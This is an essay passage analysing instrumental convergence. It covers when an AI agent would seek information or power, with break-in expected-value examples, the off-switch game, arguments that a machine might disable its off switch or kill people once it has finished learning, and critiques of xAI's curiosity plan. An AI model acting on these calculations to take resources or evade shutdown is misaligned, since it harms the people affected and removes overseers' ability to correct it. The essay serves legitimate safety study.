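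Adding a third prize shows the difference. Suppose one box contains a gold coin and the other is empty, and the agent can take a silver coin instead of opening either. The detector still widens the range of lotteries, but not in every direction, since an agent that likes silver best will take the silver coin with or without a reading. If agents' utilities for gold, silver and nothing are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a free reading improves the prospects of 60% of agents and makes no difference to the rest. If the indifferent agents choose at random with equal odds, 80% of all agents will take the reading.

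### A direction without a size

Agents may also accept some risk to reach a more powerful position. Tarsney considers an agent that can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads either to a more powerful position or to a bad outcome. If the new position extends its range in every direction, the agent will take the gamble as long as the risk is low enough.

How low the risk must be depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose it wants the £100, and an attempt to get better information might leave it with nothing. An agent that would otherwise guess should accept a risk of up to 37.5% for one reading. An agent that already has seven readings should accept at most 1.4% for two more, and one with 25 readings at most 0.04% for certainty. Propositions 1 and 2 hold whether the agent has almost everything or almost nothing left to learn, so they give the direction of the drive but not its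 size.

They also couldn't show that the total value of information is unlimited. Tarsney assumes a finite number of outcomes, so he can put every utility on a scale from 0 to 1, where no amount of information can be worth more than 1. Evidence also can't let an agent achieve more than its available actions allow. Once the agent can see the money, only a new action, such as opening a third box with a different prize, could add to its power.

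He also proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could reliably predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it in the first position but has a 92% chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it in the first position and a 25% chance in the second. The same goes for information, because a map of the minefields is worth more to an agent with one outcome to avoid, while a map of the gold is worth more to an agent with one outcome to reach. Without knowing which kind of goal is more common, nobody can say which position or map random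 agents will tend to prefer.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that something would be valuable to have, and that it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to make that much because the money isn't worth the time or the risk of failure. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is obviously worth having. But free birthday candles are also worth having, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard them.

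Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random to find out what it would pursue, but he lets it care about everything that distinguishes one course of action from another. He proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, such desires are equally likely to favour either. His assumption also weakens the case for taking free information, because an agent may dislike having looked, and then looking and ignoring the result is worse for it than not looking.

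The two-box example has eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent looked, which box it opened and where the money was. Suppose the agent's utility for each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If looking inside the boxes before choosing is free, the agent will look only about 58% of the time. Looking is still more likely than not, because it lets the agent adapt its choice to what it finds, but the near-certainty in Proposition 2 no longer holds.

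Which assumption is better depends on the agent. Tarsney's fits an agent that wants information purely as a means and has no preferences about how it gets it. Gallow's better fits an agent that cares about privacy, since it would object to having looked even if looking had no further consequences.

Gallow does find that random desires favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards cognitive enhancement, and suspects that enhancement leaves more to chance, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. This last point seems weak, since a beginner who lets a grandmaster take over a chess game can't predict the moves but can be fairly sure of the result.

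He also describes an agent that wants only paperclips but would pay some of them not to know something. Yesterday, someone who can predict its behaviour perfectly gave it 100 paperclips if they foresaw that it would hand over one today, and none otherwise. Before it decides whether to hand one over, they will tell it what they predicted unless it pays them 90 paperclips to keep quiet. The agent always picks the action that it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over one paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it received 100. If it knows the prediction, handing one over just loses it a paperclip, so it would refuse, and from this it can infer that the predictor gave it nothing. It therefore pays the 90 and ends up with nine paperclips instead of none.

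An agent that could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip would not benefit from ignorance and would end up with 99. Cases like this fall outside Tarsney's framework, because in his trees the probabilities at each chance event don't depend on what the agent will do later. Such cases could still arise for AI systems, since people can inspect an AI's program more easily than a human brain.

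### How much, and compared with what

An agent that pursues power may want only a little of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that he hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank, and that very few people try to take over the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many kinds of agent would pursue something far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Similarly, an agent that seeks information may have a reason to take one more reading without having a reason to seize every observatory on Earth.

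Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who counted the ways of assigning rewards to the situations an agent could be in. Shutdown leaves the agent in one situation permanently, while staying on lets it reach many, so most assignments favour staying on. Thorstad imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large network of situations where an agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. By the same count, most agents would choose to go there, and designers could make them harmless by telling them about it. If agents would instead notice that the situations in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of situations is a poor guide to what agents will choose. Counting bits of information can mislead in the same way, because a thousand coin tosses yield a thousand bits that are of no use if nobody has bet on them.

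He also doubts that advanced systems would have goals ruthless enough to cause a catastrophe. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it said no on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what advanced systems would do, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that the attack was unethical, and few of them held back.

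Sharadin holds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but few agents will face only those two options. Sharadin argues against the alarming claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

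The million might help a little, for instance by paying for a taxi to another shop if the first had run out. But Sharadin thinks such reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak, and an agent acts on a very weak reason only if it has no stronger reason against. His comparison suits information especially well. In the two-box example, seeing the money is worth £50 to an agent that would otherwise guess, but only £3.33 to one that would otherwise rely on seven readings.

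Tarsney was replying partly to Gallow and partly to an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He accepts that his first two propositions are mathematically elementary, but he thinks they matter because they show that agents will take risks to gain power, not merely accept it when doing so has no downside. He adds that if nothing is known about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Agents that care about their own actions might therefore still seek power more often than not, and he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so is more than enough to worry about.

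This reply is reasonable for an agent people know nothing about. But developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and they may train it to leave other people's secrets alone. Tarsney leaves open whether that training works.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes the more radical objection that instrumental goals won't converge at all, because so many things interact in the real world that no physical computer could calculate the utility of every possible outcome. This conclusion seems too strong, since an agent doesn't need a complete utility function to suspect that a locked room contains what it is looking for.

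### From wanting information to taking control

The argument that a need for information leads to power-seeking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has reason to want more information.
2. To get it, the agent needs sensors, experiments, computers, or access to places and records.
3. Other people own these things or want them for something else.
4. Therefore, the agent has reason to take control of them.

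*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step from an AI system to a catastrophe needs separate support. The last step is the weakest here, because the agent could also buy the information, ask for it, or do without it.

Suppose the information is worth v to the agent, an attempt to take it costs c and fails with probability p, and a failure would lose the agent L, which includes everything else it expects to achieve. Taking the information is better than doing without it if

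(1 − p)v > c + pL.

If the agent could buy the same information for a price b, taking it is better than buying it only if

b > c + p(v + L).

For example, suppose an agent manages a factory and wants only profit. Knowing a rival's prices would be worth £10,000 to it. It could break into the rival's computers, which would take £500 of effort, or buy a market report with the same facts for £1,000. If someone caught it breaking in, its owners would shut it down, and it would lose £1 million in future profits.

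| Chance that the break-in fails | Expected gain from breaking in | Gain from buying the report | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £9,500 | £9,000 | Break in |
| 0.1% | £8,490 | £9,000 | Buy |
| 1% | −£600 | £9,000 | Buy |
| 10% | −£91,500 | £9,000 | Buy |

If nobody sold such a report, the agent would break in whenever the risk was below about 0.9%. These calculations don't include the harm to the rival, which affects the agent's choice only if the agent cares about the rival or if other people penalize the agent for the harm.

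### If the need is bounded

When an agent's need for information saturates, the value of the next piece eventually becomes too small to justify any fixed amount of effort or risk. The power-seeking argument then can't show that the agent will keep taking control of more and more. For example, a factory manager who breaks in to learn a rival's prices has no reason to break in again if those prices never change.

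An agent can still cause a catastrophe without expanding forever if it takes something that people can't get back, and a single break-in may be enough. Its need for information could also be finite but enormous, like that of the cheesecake maximiser, which used up a galaxy experimenting with recipes before it stopped.

If an agent's need for information is bounded, most of the danger comes at the beginning, because an agent has most to gain from information when it knows least. This is partly reassuring, since a new system has had little time to acquire the means to take anything, and its makers are probably watching it closely. It is less reassuring if the agent keeps moving to new tasks, because each gives it new things to learn, perhaps after it has become more capable and people have stopped watching.

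An agent that has learned everything it needs still has no reason to return the resources it took. It may find another use for a laboratory, or take it apart for materials. A limit on the need for information removes one reason for seeking power, but the agent may have a stronger reason than before to acquire matter, because better methods can make matter more valuable to it.

If the drive for information has a low limit, it would at least be easy to satisfy. Sharadin suggests, not entirely seriously, that a basic income for every agent, including artificial ones, would ensure that none had to choose between extreme resources and nothing. A similar policy might work better for information than for money, because sharing information doesn't leave less of it for others. It would not cover facts that people want to keep secret or haven't yet discovered.

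### If the need never ends

An agent can need an unlimited total amount of information without needing an ever larger share of the world, because the equipment it needs depends on how fast it must gather information, not on the total it will ever gather. The slot-machine player's need never ends, but it grows very slowly. The captain in the fog needs reports at a steady rate, and one lookout post can supply them all as long as it gets repairs and new staff.

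The rate might keep rising if the agent keeps expanding or is competing with a rival, but the growing demand would then be explained by the expansion or rivalry rather than by a need for information alone.

An agent can also copy much of the information it wants, leaving the original in place. Tarsney makes a related point, that people don't always have to compete for power. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Information is harder to share when its value depends on other people not having it, as with a betting tip or a password. Copying can also harm people directly, as when an agent reads someone's private letters, even if that person still has them. To discover new facts, the agent needs telescopes and laboratories, which are harder to copy. But it could ask their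 owners to make the observations, and they might well agree if they had reason to trust it.

Trying to take control is itself a dangerous experiment, and an agent that keeps trying may eventually be destroyed, like the explorer that tests everything. An agent with a long future also has more to lose. In the factory example, £1 million is the value of earning £10,000 a year for ever, if each year counts 1% less than the one before. An agent with only ten years left would have about £96,000 to lose. If nobody sold the report, a break-in with a 1% risk of failure would have an expected gain of about £8,400 for this agent, compared with an expected loss of £600 for the agent that could earn for ever.

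However, a recurring need gives the agent a reason to take lasting control of a source. Suppose the rival changes its prices every year. Buying a report each year for ever would cost the equivalent of £100,000 today, while installing a permanent tap on the rival's computers would take £20,000 of effort. If the tap failed, the agent would lose all the future reports, which are worth £1 million to it, as well as its other £1 million. The tap is still better than buying the reports if its chance of failure is below 4%. That limit is about 80 times the one for a single report, which the agent would break in to get, rather than pay, only if the risk were below 0.05%.

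This is the best case that an endless need for information leads to power-seeking, but the need doesn't have to be endless. If the agent needed the reports for only a hundred years, it would still accept a risk of about 2.7% to install the tap. An agent that discounts the future acts much the same whether its need is long or infinite. Its decision depends on how much the information is worth over the period it cares about, compared with what it must give up and risk to take it.

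### With and without opposition

Tarsney thinks that convergence arguments predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. The arguments predict much less if future agents live in a world like the present one, where trying to gain power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power.

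The same contrast applies to information. If an agent can take information without opposition or effort, any positive value is enough to justify taking it, so a bounded need for information does little to protect people who can't stop the agent. An agent that wants only its 32 paperclips, and could gain less than three billionths of a pound from all the tests it might still run, would have reason to take the test equipment from them.

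Strong opposition can restrain agents of both kinds. If a break-in had a 10% chance of failing, the factory manager would need a fact worth about £112,000 to justify it, even if nobody sold the information. With no chance of failure, a fact worth just over £500 would be enough. At a 10% risk, the manager wouldn't break in for a single £10,000 fact, even if the supply of such facts were endless, but might do so to take them all at once.

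Opposition also gives the agent a reason to learn how strong the opposition is. Suppose the manager thinks the rival's computers are equally likely to be unguarded, in which case a break-in would certainly succeed, or guarded well enough that a break-in would have a 10% chance of failure. Without knowing which, it should buy the report for £1,000. If it could find out first, half the time it would discover that there were no guards and save £500 by breaking in, so finding out is worth £250. An agent that people have deterred from taking things may therefore watch them more closely than one that never had to fear them. Deterrence also fails if the agent thinks the guards are weaker than they are. People who rely on deterrence therefore have a reason to let the agent learn how good their defences are, but not how to get past them.

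## People as a source of information for an AI

An AI that needs to learn something from people has a reason to keep them alive and able to answer, at least until it has learned what it needs. Some researchers hope that a machine unsure of what people want will let them switch it off, because it could learn something from their decision. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok language models, hopes that a machine curious about the universe will preserve humanity because people are interesting. There is less reason for either hope if the machine can finish learning from people.

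### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person's control, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by announcing the plan and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

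Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. The person knows its actual value and will stop the plan if it is bad. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it defers, the value is 10 when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than acting at once.

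| Chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Advantage of deferring over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the best alternative is for the robot to switch itself off.

The advantage is the value of the information in the person's answer. In general, if U is the value of the plan to the person, the advantage is

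Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the expected benefit of the plan in the cases where it is good, and the second is the expected harm in the cases where it is bad. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive as long as the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem.

The robot benefits only because the person's decision depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning switched the robot off 30% of the time regardless of the plan's value, waiting would give it an expected 0.7 instead of 1, so it would do better to protect itself from the lightning.

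The robot gains less from deferring as it learns. At 99% confidence, it gains only 0.2 points from the person's answer, so it will act without asking if waiting would lose it half a point. Its designers could try to keep it less sure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants does less for the person, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a need for balance, since a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

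### When the person may be wrong

Real people sometimes reject things that would be good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Letting the toddler switch the car off would be reckless.

Suppose the person in the example gives the wrong answer a fraction ε of the time. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for the robot to defer. At 70% confidence, the robot expects 7 − 13ε from deferring, so it should defer unless the person is wrong more than 46% of the time. At 99% confidence, it expects 9.9 − 10.1ε, so it should act without permission if the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

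Neth (2025) makes this point in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with the example of an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. The expected value of booking at once is 40, while that of asking first is 40.5 if Alice's answer is certain to be right. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will be misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob should book without asking.

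This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because when Rob defers to Alice, it learns her answer but also gives up the option of booking against her wishes. Rob would always be willing to hear her answer if it could still choose freely afterwards. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, it would book the hotel even after hearing her say no. The value of information by itself therefore gives a machine a reason to listen to a person but not to obey. In the original game, listening and obeying lead to the same action because the person is never wrong.

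Neth also doubts that machines will always value listening. Exact updating of beliefs takes too much computation for most realistic problems, and a machine that assigns some probability to updating badly can rationally refuse free information.

These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that it will be rare. Neth, however, sees no good reason to expect failures of deference to be rare, and thinks that one could be catastrophic if it led to an irreversible change. Designers also have to get the machine's starting beliefs right if it asks people what they want only when those beliefs leave enough doubt. Neth suspects that this is just as hard as specifying exactly what people want, which the game was meant to make unnecessary by having the machine ask.

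### A machine that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only evidence the robot can get about its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky objects that an advanced machine would have good reason to do this.

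Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, they point out that it doesn't know the colour, and that a future they controlled would probably contain plenty of it. The machine asks what the colour is, and they say red. It then has no reason to leave them in charge, so it kills them and makes red paperclips.

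The same thing can happen in the numerical example. If the robot could disable its switch and then find out for itself whether the plan was good, its expected value would be 7, the same as from deferring. If it could also replace a bad plan with another worth 5, its expected value would be 8.5. A robot that has been switched off can't make a second plan, so this robot would rather disable the switch and check the plan itself than let a person decide.

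Yudkowsky expects the machine to stop investigating people's wishes, even if it is still uncertain about them, when further evidence is worth less than the effort of getting it. This is saturation in the sense used here. He adds that the machine could foresee reaching this point, so it might resist being switched off long before it had finished learning, in order to act later on what it would have learned.

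If the machine has correctly learned what people want, it may do little harm for them to lose their veto. The danger is that it becomes confident of something false. Suppose it assigns a terrible plan a value of +10 with complete certainty, and predicts that people will stop it. By its own estimate, deferring to them would lose all 10 points, so it has the strongest reason to disable the off switch when people most need to use it.

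Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the game, replied that a well-designed machine wouldn't get into this position. It would begin with broad beliefs about what people want and narrow them gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as it learned. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. Even then, a machine whose final estimate was only 0.1% off might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would settle on something far from human values. Alexander thought they disagreed about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing would correct, and he declined to say who was right.

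Broad starting beliefs don't seem to be enough, because the machine also needs a correct rule for inferring what people want from what they do. Alexander mentions rewriting his article several times, frowning and occasionally cursing the keyboard. A machine with a bad rule might conclude that he enjoyed writing and deleting articles, and watching him do it again would only make it more confident. The paperclip maker whose ruler is a millimetre too short has the same problem, since it can't find the error by measuring again. Yudkowsky's worry is therefore reasonable for a machine with a faulty rule, but it doesn't show that every rule must be faulty.

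Russell also argued that watching people is itself an action they might want to stop. If the watching is completely harmless, it doesn't matter that the machine continues. If it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, the machine can't be sure people would allow it, so it should ask first. This is a good reply while the machine still has such doubts, but it doesn't protect people from a machine that is already confident that they would want it to keep watching, or that they would be wrong to object.

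### Reasons to defer that might last

People's wishes are complicated, so a machine might always remain somewhat unsure of them, but this gives it a reason to defer only if people can reduce its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine that can learn nothing more about its objective behaves exactly as if it were certain that its objective was the average of the possibilities. In the 70% example, it would treat the plan as worth 1 and carry it out. A machine will keep deferring only if it is unsure about something that people know and that it can't easily find out in another way.

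A person might know a fact about the world that an AI doesn't. A robot gardener may know that its owner wants the hedge cut and that she wouldn't want to disturb a nest, but not know that a bird is nesting in the hedge. If she tells it to stop, it has a reason to obey, because she may have seen the nest, even though it has nothing left to learn about her wishes. However, a machine with better sensors than any person would seldom be in this position.

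A steadier reason is that people's wishes change. Suppose the robot knows that its plan is good this year, but there is a 5% chance that the person will have changed her mind by next year. If it doesn't ask again, it will then be only 95% confident, and deferring will be worth one point. Since this can happen every year, the need for information never ends, as with the captain in the fog. But the robot might learn about the change by watching her, without letting her stop it. It might also find it easier to influence her wishes than to track them. Neth mentions the related worry that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

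A machine could also defer for reasons that don't depend on information. Its designers might train it to value obeying an order to stop, or try to make it indifferent to being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit earlier work by Soares and others with a method for creating this indifference, though at best it leaves the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

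Such a motive need not fade as the machine learns, but it may have to be strong. If the machine is sure that its plan is worth 10 points and expects people to stop a good plan once in a thousand times, it loses an average of 0.01 points by deferring, so a slight preference for obeying is enough. If people are instead certain to reject the plan, the preference has to outweigh all 10 points. A preference that strong may be difficult to train, but obeying an order to stop is much simpler to specify than everything people want.

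### Curiosity about people

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thought such an AI would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

In the off-switch game, people are a source of evidence about which plan is best, so the machine's interest in them is instrumental. A machine that wanted only paperclips might study people closely until it knew that they couldn't stop it, and then lose interest. Musk's argument works only if the machine instead values knowledge as a final goal, like the child who loves dinosaurs in the forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful*. Such a machine could study people without having any decision in mind. But it may eventually learn what it wants to know about them, or find other subjects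 more interesting.

Alexander criticised xAI's alignment plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out. Alexander also expects that an AI could learn about people more efficiently by scanning them and running simulations than by leaving human society intact.

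He also doubts that anyone could train the right kind of curiosity into an AI. An AI that had explored jungles and distant moons during training might turn out to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and the easiest way to know that would be to empty the solar system. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This shows that instructions can badly misfire, but it is weak evidence about what a much more advanced system would value.

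Musk still held the view in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that eliminating humanity would be "much less interesting" than seeing it grow and prosper. He described this as a matter of probabilities and didn't expect people to remain in control of far more intelligent machines. It is less clear whether xAI still follows the plan. SpaceX acquired xAI that month, and in March *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk was rebuilding xAI from the ground up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team had left and that Musk responded that safety was everyone's job.

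### What it would take to keep people interesting

The same interview contains the best reply to Alexander. Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find something else more interesting than people. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would lose the information associated with humanity, including how humanity might develop. On this argument, people only have to be worth the small share of the universe they use, even if something else is more interesting. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with access to the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth alone.

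The reply also partly answers the point about the happy rats. A living society keeps producing events that nobody has seen before, and a simulation of it could become inaccurate unless the AI sometimes checked it against real people. Killing everyone would also be hard to undo, so an AI that might later think of new questions has a further reason to wait.

But the AI would compare people with the most informative other use of the same resources, not with a few more identical robots. Suppose that other use would produce one unit of knowledge a year, while studying people would produce 100 units in the first year and half as many each year after that. In the eighth year, studying people would produce less than one unit, and the AI would do better to switch. If human society also generated two units of new knowledge every year, the AI would keep human society forever. But if the AI then found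 a project that would produce three units a year with the same resources, it would give up human society for that project in the eighth year.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such a project would almost certainly exist. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds an AI could build and study wouldn't be human, and that an AI interested in history could keep records of people instead of keeping them alive. Musk's reply is stronger if there is enough matter for the AI to carry out the other projects elsewhere. But even then, the AI might learn nearly as much from a few thousand people in a reserve as from billions living freely. When Patel pointed out that humans don't try to expand the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans have set aside protected zones for them. Chimpanzees survive in those zones,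 but people decide how large the zones are.
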